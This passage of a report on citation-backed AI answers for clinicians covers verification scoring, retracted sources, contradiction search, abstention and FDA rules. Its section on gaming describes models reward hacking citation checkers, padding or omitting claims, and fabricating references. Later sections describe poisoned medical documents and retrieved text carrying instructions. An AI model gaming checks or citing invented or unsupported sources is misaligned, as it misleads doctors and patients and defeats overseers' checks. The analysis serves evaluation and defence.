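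4. It calculates a score between 0 and 1, called the hard-to-vary (HV) score.
5. It accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold between 0.5 and 0.95. The threshold depends on how bold the claim is and rises as more papers become available.

The formula for the score is:

HV = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = ln[(S + λ) / (R + λ)] − α × ln(1 + N)

The constant λ keeps the ratio from becoming extreme when one side has little evidence, and α controls how much neutral papers lower the score. Mohole and colleagues tuned both on 60 claims from another dataset.

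In an invented example, λ is 0.1 and there are no neutral papers. A trial with a quality of 0.9 supports the claim, and a study with a quality of 0.4 refutes it. A second supporting paper has a quality of 0.8 but adds only 0.2, because its text closely resembles the trial's (ρ = 0.75). S is then 1.1 and R is 0.4, so the score is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.5), or 0.71. The system would accept the claim with a threshold of 0.6 and reject it with one of 0.8.

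The penalty for similar text doesn't reliably prevent double counting. If the second paper reported the same trial in different words, with ρ at 0.1, it would add 0.72 and raise the score to 0.77. In one of their extra tests, on septic shock, Krishna and colleagues compared the key passage from a trial's main report with two other passages. Of the distinct words in each pair of passages, 11% appeared in both when the other passage came from a second report on the same trial, and 42% when it came from an independent trial. The researchers chose these passages for their high or low overlap, so the test shows only that word overlap can be misleading, not how often it is.

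Mohole and colleagues tested VERIRAG on 100 claims, mostly invalid ones from retracted papers. They used four sets of evidence to simulate a growing literature. Their measure was the average of two F₁ scores, one for valid claims and one for invalid claims. VERIRAG scored from 0.53 on the earliest evidence to 0.65 on the latest, and the best of four rival methods scored from 0.40 to 0.53. (The researchers recreated the rivals with prompts instead of running the original systems.)

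These scores are less impressive than they look because the test had only about five valid claims, and about 20 invalid ones for each of them. A program that rejected every claim would score about 0.49, which is more than any of the rivals scored on the first two sets of evidence. VERIRAG beat that by 0.04 to 0.17. On the third set, removing the adjustable threshold cut its score from 0.59 to 0.22, while removing the HV score cut it to 0.37. Much of its success therefore seems to depend on how readily it rejects claims.

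The audit also needs better testing. Mohole and colleagues had two other language models review it, and these agreed on 70% to 99% of papers, depending on the check. They report no comparison with human statisticians. An audit of the text can miss problems in the data. VERIRAG accepted a claim from a retracted paper that low oxygen causes inflammation in every type of arterial plaque. The paper's text made this claim, but its figure showed no statistically significant effect in early plaques.

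### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the findings reliable, for example because of a serious error or fraud. The original text may still look sound, and the paper will pass an existence check.

Models can seldom identify retracted papers from the text. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified 82% to 88% of these articles as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave wrong reasons. They made only 28 false claims of retraction in a comparison set of 34,070 articles.

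Tools marketed to researchers can also do badly. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports a test of nine free tools. The best, ChatGPT 5, handled 8 of 15 retracted articles correctly. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, all marketed for scientific work, did not give a fully correct set of answers for any article.

A low count of retracted sources can be misleading. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted articles on stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind the question, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the articles rather than recognised that they were unreliable.

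Retracted papers are simple to detect in PubMed, which labels them. Software can look up every record when it freezes the pack and again later, because a journal may retract a paper after a doctor has received the answer. The lookup won't detect a review or guideline that relied on a retracted trial, since the review usually stays in print without a warning.

### Evidence about other patients

A sound study may not support a claim if its patients differ from those the claim is about. One of Krishna and colleagues' families concerns olaparib, a drug that helps keep ovarian cancer from returning after treatment. The claim is about patients who have just had their first treatment, but one of the additions reports a good result in patients whose cancer had already come back. That result is real and concerns the same drug and disease, but it doesn't establish the claim.

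GPT-5.5 set aside the evidence about the wrong patients in all 15 aggregation calls across three families of such cases. The prompt told it to judge the claim exactly as written. Each family tested one clear mismatch, but a doctor's question may differ from a study in several ways at once, as in this comparison with an invented trial.

| Element | The doctor's question | A trial in the pack |
|---|---|---|
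| Patients | Type 2 diabetes with an eGFR of 38 | Type 2 diabetes with an eGFR above 60 |
| Treatment | Metformin, 1,000 mg a day | Metformin, 2,000 mg a day |
| Comparison | Another diabetes drug | Placebo |
| Outcome | Lactic acidosis | Blood sugar |
| Period | Several years | 12 weeks |

An answer could describe this trial accurately and cite a source for every sentence, yet barely help the doctor decide. Storing the five elements with each record would let the software show the mismatches next to the citation, but the doctor would still have to judge which mismatches matter. For example, a 12-week trial may be long enough to show an effect on blood sugar but is too short to rule out a rare harm.

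### Evidence against the claim

GPT-5.5 also recognised contrary evidence when it was given some. In a family on vitamin D, the initial evidence links taking vitamin D with calcium to fewer falls among older people, while an added trial links a large annual dose to more falls. GPT-5.5 identified a conflict in every call for this family and for two similar ones. Finding contrary evidence seems to be harder than recognising it.

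TREC 2025, the latest edition of the search evaluation to report results on this question, included a task that tested it. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes the task, which used 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions. One sentence suggests that meditation, or an hour with dogs, can lower cortisol, a stress hormone. For each sentence, a system had to search about 26.8 million PubMed abstracts and return up to three new papers that support the sentence and up to three that contradict it. If a system found both kinds, it had to list the contradicting papers first.

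Experts assessed one set of results from each of seven teams and one from the organisers' own simple system, on ten of the questions. The best systems reached 68.33% precision for supporting papers, counting partial support. The organisers' system had the highest precision for contradicting papers, at 8.33%. For about 10% of sentences, it found at least one paper that the experts accepted as a contradiction. Three of the eight systems found no such papers.

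These figures probably exaggerate the failure. Some sentences, such as one that describes cannabidiol as a chemical found in cannabis, may have no contradicting paper. Gupta and colleagues score a sentence with no known contradiction as zero, so even a perfect system could score well below 100%. The gap between support and contradiction is still very wide, with best F₁ scores of 67.74 and 15.67 out of 100 respectively when a language model judged all the submissions.

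*Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen*, by Sahoo, N. and colleagues at GE HealthCare, one of the competing teams, explains why contradicting evidence is hard to find. Search programs look for texts on the same topic, and contradictions are rarer than agreement and harder to recognise. For example, one paper may report a link between a protein and a disease, while another reports no link after adjusting for other factors.

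Sahoo and colleagues developed their system on SciFact, a labelled set of 5,183 abstracts. They scored each search by the rank of the first correct abstract, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. Plain BM25 keyword search averaged 0.109 when searching for abstracts that contradicted a claim. They then searched deeper, kept only sentences with negative wording such as "no evidence of", and used a small language model to classify those sentences. This raised the average to 0.750 with BM25 and 0.766 with vector search, so the extra steps mattered much more than the choice of search method.

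The improvement barely carried over to PubMed. The experts put the BM25 version's precision for contradictions at 5%, and it found an accepted contradiction for 6.67% of sentences. SciFact is thousands of times smaller, so contradictions are easier to find there. The filter also discards any contradiction without negative wording. For example, a sentence reporting that vitamin D increased falls could contradict the claim without using a negative word.

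A second task asked systems to write cited answers to health questions. An automatic judge gave the final system from Sahoo and colleagues at GE HealthCare a perfect score for avoiding citations that contradict the text, and 95.39% for supporting citations. The team says it had no time to add its contradiction search to this system, so the evidence pack given to GPT-4o contained only papers retrieved as support. The perfect score reflects that missing search and doesn't show that the answers were balanced.

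The experts also rated citations more strictly than the automatic judge did. For an earlier version of the same system, the judge rated 94.43% of citations as supporting and none as contradicting, while the experts rated 51.72% as supporting and 1.29% as contradicting.

A hospital could run a separate search for contrary evidence and reserve places in the pack for what it finds. At the precision seen in TREC, most of those places would go to papers that don't contradict the claim, so a person or a second model would need to review the results before they are added. A search that finds no contradiction is also weak evidence that none exists, so the system should report that it found none, without claiming that the studies agree.

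### Too little evidence to answer

Evidence can be accurate and balanced but still too thin for any conclusion. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the context, meaning the material supplied with a question, as sufficient if a plausible answer exists given the information in it. This test needs only the question and the evidence, so unlike a support check, it can run before the model writes anything.

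In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the only context is that he lives in Paris. That context is insufficient because he could live in Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient with the added detail that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

Sufficient evidence can be out of date, just as a supporting passage can. The definition also counts contradictory evidence as insufficient. Records A and B are therefore sufficient for the question "What does the FDA advise?" but arguably not for "Should I start metformin?" If the software declined to answer the second question, it would not tell the doctor that the two authorities disagree, which is probably the most useful thing the doctor could learn.

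A language model can apply the test fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Checking only whether the context contained the known correct answer agreed with the labels on 81%, and that method can't be used for a new question because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

Counting retrieved passages is a poor substitute for checking whether they contain the answer. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* describes a change to the search in a system that answers questions about Mexican regulations. The new search returned passages above the minimum similarity score for 44 of 50 questions, up from 25, but the number of questions whose passages contained the answer rose by only one. If the system had abstained only when the pack was empty, this change would have led it to attempt 19 more questions,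 with the evidence to answer perhaps one of them.

### When to abstain

Models often answer when they should not, and giving them documents can make this worse. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered some of the questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents did not contain enough information.

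Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would prevent those errors but lose many correct answers. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Often the model could answer from its training alone, or the context filled a gap in what it had learned. Some correct answers were lucky guesses, especially on yes-or-no questions.

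Losing these answers matters less in a system that promises evidence for every claim, because the pack would not adequately support them. The doctor may still want such an answer, but only with a clear warning that the pack does not establish it.

Joren and colleagues tried a less drastic rule. They combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence estimate to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and had the system abstain when the risk was too high. At many settings, this gave more accurate answers than confidence alone for the same number of questions answered. The gains ranged from 2% to 10%, though one model showed no gain on one set of difficult questions. Training models to reply "I don't know" worked less well, since they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

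The right setting depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth b and a wrong one costs h, and abstaining counts as zero, then the system should answer only when its probability of being correct, p, satisfies:

p > h / (b + h)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. For a question about opening hours, where the harm and the benefit are about equal, 50% is enough. The rule works only if the system's estimates of this probability are accurate, so a hospital would have to test them on its own questions.

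Abstaining has its own risks in medicine, because the doctor still has to decide. If the system refuses too often, she may turn to a chatbot that always answers and shows no sources. Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on general-knowledge questions, so their abstention rates are weak evidence of how current medical systems behave.

A partial answer is often better than a refusal. If the pack held only record A, the system could report the FDA's advice and add that it found no evidence on whether a lower dose would be safe for this patient. The doctor would then know what to look for next. The missing evidence should not reassure the doctor, any more than a package insert that doesn't mention a drug combination should.

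## How citation checks are gamed

Once a hospital chooses systems by their support rate, developers have a reason to raise that rate, either by improving support or by gaming the citation check. Gaming means raising the score without improving the support it is meant to measure. If gaming is common, the sixth premise of the argument fails, because a higher score no longer reflects better evidence.

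Gaming is a repeated behaviour that persists because it raises a model's score. For example, a model trained to maximise citation coverage may start attaching a label to every sentence, whatever the record contains. A model that once writes label B instead of A has made an ordinary error, which does not raise its score. Gaming can arise without anyone intending it. A high score is not evidence of deceit, which would require someone to know that a citation is bad and use it to mislead.

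In machine learning, a model that learns to game a check during training is said to be reward hacking. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) defines this as exploiting a badly specified objective to earn a high reward while violating what the designer wanted. Developers create similar pressure when they pick whichever version scores best, as do people who write documents that they want search software to find.

### Training against a faulty checker

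A model trained by reinforcement learning to pass a citation check learns to produce whatever the check accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers that make mistakes, many of them in mathematics and programming, and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it occurs.

For random mistakes, they use a simple measure:

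J = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected)

In theory, the model learns at a speed proportional to J, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. The invented checker that missed 10% of unsupported claims and rejected 5% of supported ones has a J of 0.85, so random mistakes at those rates would slow training only slightly. In one experiment, a model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. (Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.)

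Predictable mistakes in a checker can do far more damage. When a checker accepted any answer with a certain easily produced feature, the model learned to produce that feature instead of the right answer, and its accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

Suppose a citation checker misses 10% of unsupported claims, and every claim it misses restates a range as an exact figure. A model trained against the checker can learn to make more claims of this kind, and the share of unsupported claims that get through will then rise well above 10%. A checker that agreed with doctors before the model was trained therefore needs to be tested again on answers the model writes after training. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

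### A test of the reward-hacking explanation

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether training of this kind explains why models invent references. He registered his predictions and methods before querying any model. His 900 questions were split equally among US federal court cases, scientific literature and medicine. He asked for well-known works in a third of them, real but rarely cited works in another third, and works that do not exist in the rest.

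He put these questions to 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). They came from three openly available models, each with a base version, trained only to predict text, and three later versions from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. None could search for sources.

On the real but rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base versions to 56.7% for final versions. Asking for citations also had a large effect. The table gives the estimated share across all the questions.

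| Version | No mention of citations | Asked for at least two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers do not explain this difference. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning citations, the fabrication rate was 28 points lower than when he asked for citations.

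The base versions look careful mainly because they seldom cited anything. One gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for its final version. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, which reduced the 47.8-point difference to 41.5 points. One of the three was a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations, in 71.7% of answers compared with 47.8% when not asked.

To test whether a careless reward could favour this behaviour, Naboulsi trained a small program to choose between answers by the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and journals looked. The program never checked whether the cited works existed. It chose the post-trained answer over the base one in 86% of pairs, but in only 51.6% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, which is close to chance. It was therefore rewarding quantity almost entirely. Because he built the program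 himself, the result shows what such a reward would favour but is not evidence that any developer has used one.

His own conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". He had predicted that fabrication would rise most for rarely cited works, where a real answer exists but the model probably can't recall it. Instead, it rose for every kind of question, with no extra rise for rarely cited works. Most of the increase was also present after the earliest stage of post-training, when a model imitates example answers and earns no reward. That makes reward hacking a less natural explanation.

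Instruction-following could explain the results just as well. Post-trained models do what the user asks, so a model that must give two citations and cannot look anything up will invent them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training. They could train two copies of one model, rewarding one for every citation and the other only for citations to real works, and compare their fabrication rates.

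The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. An LLM judge settled the doubtful citations, and in a sample that Naboulsi labelled alone, about a fifth of the citations marked as fabricated were real. An answer also counts as fabricated if any of its citations is, so giving more citations automatically raises the rate. Adjusting for the number of citations in the enlarged study cut the odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no effect.

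Naboulsi trained a program to tell one small model's fabricated citations from its real ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUC of 0.886. A program trained to recognise false statements in general did no better than chance on the same citations. The difference in internal activity doesn't show that the model knows a citation is fake, and Naboulsi doesn't claim that the models deceive anyone.

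With an evidence pack, checking that every cited work is in the pack would reject invented works. Rewarding the model for the number of citations could still do harm, because it could cite records from the pack for sentences they do not support.

### A shorter answer with a higher score

A support check penalises bad citations but not omissions, so a model or developer can satisfy it by leaving things out. Suppose, as an invented example, that two answers respond to the doctor's metformin question. Experts have listed five points that a good answer must contain, including the warning to stop the drug if the patient's eGFR falls below 30. The long answer makes ten claims, and the eight that are supported cover all five points. The short answer makes four claims, all supported, but leaves out the warning and covers only the other four points.

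| Measure | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Required points covered | 5 of 5 (100%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| F₁ of the two | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Required points, with the warning counted four times | 8 of 8 (100%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| F₁ with that weighting | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The short answer scores higher on support rate, although it is the more dangerous of the two. It would also score higher on citation recall as *MedCite* defines it, because that metric divides by the number of claims the answer makes and so does not count anything left out.

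Measuring how many of the required points each answer covers exposes the omission. But combining coverage with the support rate in the usual way only produces a tie, because a missing warning counts the same as any other missing point. If the warning is given extra weight, the short answer scores lower. A hospital could also fail any answer that omits a required warning, whatever its other scores.

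*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a training reward that combines weighted coverage of a list of criteria with the share of the answer's content that is both correct and necessary. The necessity requirement matters because a model can also raise its support rate by adding safe, irrelevant facts.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training that rewarded only the share of correct facts raised that share by 24.7 percentage points. The answers also contained more supported facts, so the model had not simply become brief. But the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, apparently because some of the facts had little to do with the question. When a reward for relevance was added, the share of correct facts still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate increased to 54.4%.

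Rewarding coverage alone fails in the opposite way. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a model answered chemistry questions using software tools, and one version of the reward counted only how many of the necessary tool calls it made. The model made an average of 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed. It made 98% of the necessary calls, but in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance before giving an answer. Penalising unnecessary calls solved the problem.

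A list of required points exists only for test questions. For a live question, a second model could list the warnings in the evidence pack and flag any that the answer leaves out. This would catch the missing eGFR limit, which is in record A, but not a warning that the search missed.

### ECPO's evidence score

Some developers make the training reward depend on traceable evidence. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), a language model judges a search agent's work against a list of criteria, including support from citations, and the reward depends on the share of criteria met. The agent can therefore learn to exploit any predictable mistake the judge makes.

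Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ECPO*, use fixed rules instead. Their model reads a set of documents and ranks the people or groups mentioned by how well the text shows each one carrying out an activity in stages, from preparation to outcome. For each candidate, it must cite the stretches of text that show each stage. Software then scores the evidence:

Score = 0.30 × steps + 0.20 × roles + 0.25 × traceability + 0.10 × order − 0.15 × defects

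| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Steps | Share of the stages that have valid evidence |
| Roles | Share of the required roles, such as who acted, that the evidence supports |
| Traceability | Share of the citations that lead back to the candidate |
| Order | Share of the checkable stages that occur in the expected order |
| Defects | Share of the citations with a fault, such as being a duplicate or pointing outside the supplied documents |

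The software removes the candidate's identity and rank before scoring, then tries to identify the candidate from the evidence alone. It compares the evidence with every candidate and accepts the best match only if it scores at least 0.55 and leads the next by at least 0.10. The model earns a reward when the accepted match is the candidate it submitted the evidence for. Separate parts of the reward cover the ranking and the validity of the citations.

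Suppose a set of four citations covers three of four stages and four of five roles, in the right order, but one citation is defective and does not lead back to the candidate. The score is 0.225 + 0.16 + 0.1875 + 0.10 − 0.0375, or 0.635. Without the defective citation, it would be 0.735. Padding therefore lowers the model's score, as does leaving out a stage.

Hu and colleagues tested this on two collections of text about events. The software traced 65% of the evidence sets back to the right candidate on one collection and 49% on the other. The best comparison system, which ranks the candidates first and then looks for evidence, reached 53% and 40%. That system was slightly better at ordinary ranking (NDCG@10 of 0.72 and 0.63, against 0.70 and 0.61) and needed much less computation.

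A model trained against one checker may learn only to score well with that checker, so Hu and colleagues also used two that were not used in training. Most of ECPO's improvement seems to be real. On the first collection, its lead in a ranking score that counts only traceable evidence was 0.09 with the training checker and 0.07 and 0.06 with the others. People who did not know which system had produced the evidence judged that ECPO's evidence favoured the chosen candidate over the strongest alternative in 76% and 69% of cases, compared with 64% and 59% for the comparison system.

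A model could still earn credit by citing passages that are about a candidate but don't support its ranking. When Hu and colleagues replaced the cited text with random passages about the same candidate, one of the independent checkers still identified that candidate in 52% and 40% of cases, down from 68% and 53%. In a medical system, a passage that only mentions metformin could earn credit for an answer about its dose. The formula also has no penalty for ignoring contrary evidence, so a model could omit the FDA's advice in record A without losing points. Hu and colleagues did not test ECPO on medical questions.

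### Tuning without training

A developer can often game a check without retraining the model, by trying many versions and publishing the best score. If a developer tests 20 prompts on 100 claims each, and every prompt has a true support rate of 80%, the best prompt will score about 87% on average by luck alone. The developer may sincerely believe that this prompt is better, but its score will probably fall on new questions.

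A check can also be gamed through the choice of its settings. In *Verifiable by Construction*, for example, GPT-4.1 mini's coverage depended heavily on how many claims each citation could cover. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem in mathematics, where four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were all equivalent to the correct one.

A hospital can guard against this by setting the rules before testing and using its own questions, which the developer hasn't seen. Adding LLM judges helps less than one might expect, because nine leading models provide about as much independent judgement as two, according to an estimate cited by Gupta and Joshi.

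### Documents written to be retrieved

The people who write documents can also influence what a system cites. Companies that sell drugs and people who spread false medical advice both want their own pages retrieved. An answer that accurately reports a false document in the pack passes the membership and support checks, as does an answer that repeats a copying error in a record.

Researchers in Sweden showed how easily this can happen. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they invented an eye condition called bixonimania in early 2024 and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the chatbots that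 repeated the false information.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that the preprints also fooled three researchers in India, who cited them as genuine in a paper in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal later retracted the paper. A citation to either preprint would have passed an existence check until the preprint server removed them. A hospital that allows only guidelines and peer-reviewed studies as sources would have excluded the preprints, but not the Cureus paper.

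RAG-Stress showed that a single edited passage can overturn many of a model's correct medical answers. The rates it reports do not include the chance that a false document gets into the evidence pack, which depends on which documents the collection accepts and how the search ranks them.

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test that a hospital could adapt to its own guidelines. The test has 500 clinical cases from 12 areas of medicine, each with a genuine guideline excerpt and an altered one, and the model has to pick the more trustworthy. A false guideline is probably harder to notice in practice, when the genuine version is not there for comparison.

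*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of RAG attacks and defences, groups the defences by where they act. Developers can clean the collection, make the search more robust, rank suspicious documents below the cut-off, filter them out before the model answers, or flag them for attention. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking where retrieved content came from and isolating the system that processes it, because a document may contain instructions that change the model's behaviour.

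Each defence can also exclude good evidence. The soft instruction in RAG-Stress made false passages less effective, but it could also make a model ignore a genuine change to a guideline. A filter that removes documents contradicting the rest could discard the earliest report of a rare side effect. Staff should be able to see and restore what a filter has removed.

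## Can clinicians, auditors and regulators review the basis of an answer?

The last premise of the argument for relying on a cited answer is that someone able to review its basis does so. That reader must have access to the evidence, have enough time and knowledge to judge it, and look at it. A link gives a doctor immediate access to the FDA's metformin notice, but reading it and comparing it with the patient's chart takes several minutes, and a doctor with a full waiting room may never open it.

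### What the FDA expects of sources

In the United States, a reviewable basis can help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as guidelines or a patient's record.
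3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without replacing their judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), from the consulting firm Innolitics, is a transcript of the 29 January version, which replaced one issued about three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. The table lists the guidance's main recommendations and what they might mean for the metformin answer.

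| What the FDA recommends | In the metformin answer |
|---|---|
| Identify the sources, with the date or version of a guideline, and make them available to the user | The FDA notice of 8 April 2016 and the ACP's 2022 summary, both open to the doctor |
| Describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations and how well it did in tests | How the search chose the records, what kind of model wrote the answer, and how often it was wrong |
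| Show the patient's details and anything missing or unexpected | An eGFR of 38 and the date of the test, with a note if the chart has no earlier result |
| Show how the logic applies to this patient | 38 falls within the range of 30 to 45 in record A |
| Put the information that matters most to the decision first | The disagreement between records A and B, ahead of general background |

Two examples in Innolitics' transcript describe almost identical programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program meets the fourth criterion because it explains how it selected the studies, identifies their full reports, summarises the strength of each study, shows which ones best match the patient, and adds the warnings from the current drug labels. The depression program does not make the full reports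 available or show which studies best match the patient, so the FDA considers it a device.

A list of references at the end of an answer is not enough to meet this standard. A developer would also have to explain how the software chose the evidence pack, and that explanation should include any ranking weights or tie-breaking rules that decided what the doctor sees. Record B might also fall short, because it only summarises the consensus statement.

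The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. It says urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. According to the law firm Covington's commentary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 version treated urgency under the third criterion, and the FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

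Starting metformin is not urgent in this sense, but the doctor may still have only two minutes. In each example that passes, the FDA expects the professional to have enough time and training, though it says some developers may need to test this with users.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to let professionals do, so a program can meet it even if no doctor ever opens a source. A program that meets all four criteria does not need FDA clearance before sale. Congress left the judgement to the professional, so there may be no other check on an answer if the professional doesn't review its basis.

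One defence of this arrangement is that doctors have always relied on textbooks without reading the trials behind them, and the FDA does not regulate textbooks. A trained doctor will also notice some errors without checking the sources. But thousands of people read the same textbook and one of them is likely to report a mistake, while a generated answer may have only one reader.

The exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients, however well it cites its sources. The FDA may change its approach to generative AI, and in August it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper raises the possibility that patients are less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable. The FDA also asks about tools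 used by generalists instead of specialists, and notes that a device can change when its developer alters the retrieval method. A doctor who has learned to trust a system's sources may therefore be relying on a different retrieval method a month later.

The discussion paper sets no new requirements, but the FDA official in charge has said that the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. By November the agency had received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

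### Do citations change what readers do?

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service that receives more than a million questions a day from US doctors, with three general models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four systems answered 620 questions that had been sent to OpenEvidence, rewritten to protect privacy. 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them, and rated each pair on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

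The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. Among doctors who saw only the text of the answers, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 percentage points for accuracy and 38.8 for source quality. Ties were common. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons, lost 14.7% and tied in the other 40.3%.

About a third of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw the citations. Their preferences were similar, and the main difference was which general model came last. This suggests that seeing the citations had little effect on which answers doctors preferred. Oddly, the largest lead was for source quality among doctors who could not see the citations. They presumably judged it by the trials and guidelines mentioned in the text, or by their general impression of the answer.

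The doctors hardly agreed on which answers were easier to verify. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, the weighted kappa for verifiability was 9%, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. For the other four measures it was between 23% and 38%. A hospital should therefore not rely on doctors' impressions to decide whether a system's answers can be checked. It could instead ask doctors to find the passage behind a claim and decide whether it supports the claim, then measure how long they take and how often they are right.

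The median submission took 127 seconds, which is very little time to read two answers and rate them on five scales, let alone open the sources. Feng and colleagues asked for preferences and did not report whether anyone followed a citation, so the study provides little evidence about how citations are checked in a clinic.

The conditions of the comparison also favoured OpenEvidence, which supplied the questions and emailed the surveys. About half the doctors had accounts with the service. OpenEvidence still came first among those who did not, and on a set of questions from HealthBench, a public test, but its lead was smaller in both cases. On the HealthBench questions, its win difference for accuracy was 14.1 points. The doctors did not compare the answers with an independent set of correct ones, so a convincing but wrong answer could have won.

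In this study, models were poor substitutes for doctors in reviewing the answers, though using them would save time. Feng and colleagues gave the same comparisons to the three general models. The models usually agreed with the doctors about the best system but not about the order of the others. The average rank correlation with the doctors, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, and −0.067 for the three combined. These numbers are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two neighbours changes the correlation by a third of a point.

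Ding, Facciani and colleagues ran an experiment outside medicine for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). They showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

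In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Venkit and colleagues had 21 people use both ordinary search engines and services that write cited answers, and identified 16 limitations of the cited answers. The study is useful for finding problems but too small to estimate how often people check the sources.

None of these studies shows whether citations lead doctors to better decisions. A trial could test this by planting errors in cited answers and randomly assigning doctors to see the answers with or without the citations. The researchers would count how many errors each group found and how many affected the doctors' choice of treatment.

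### How much checking is realistic?

The analysts who used DealsFlow spent almost 19 minutes on each investment application, including the time to check and correct the report. An investment fund can spare that time, but a doctor in a clinic usually cannot. If each answer has eight citations and each citation takes a minute to check, a doctor who asks 20 questions a day would need 160 minutes to check them all.

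Checking only the citations that could change the decision is more realistic. For the metformin answer, these are the FDA's advice against starting the drug and the 2022 recommendation of a lower dose. If the software opens each record at the cited passage, the doctor can read both in a minute or two. She would still miss anything the pack left out.

A hospital can also have specialists review a random sample of answers afterwards. If 5% of a system's answers had a serious fault, a sample of 59 would include at least one faulty answer about 95% of the time. The hospital would learn how good the system is, but too late for the patients concerned.

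### European rules on records

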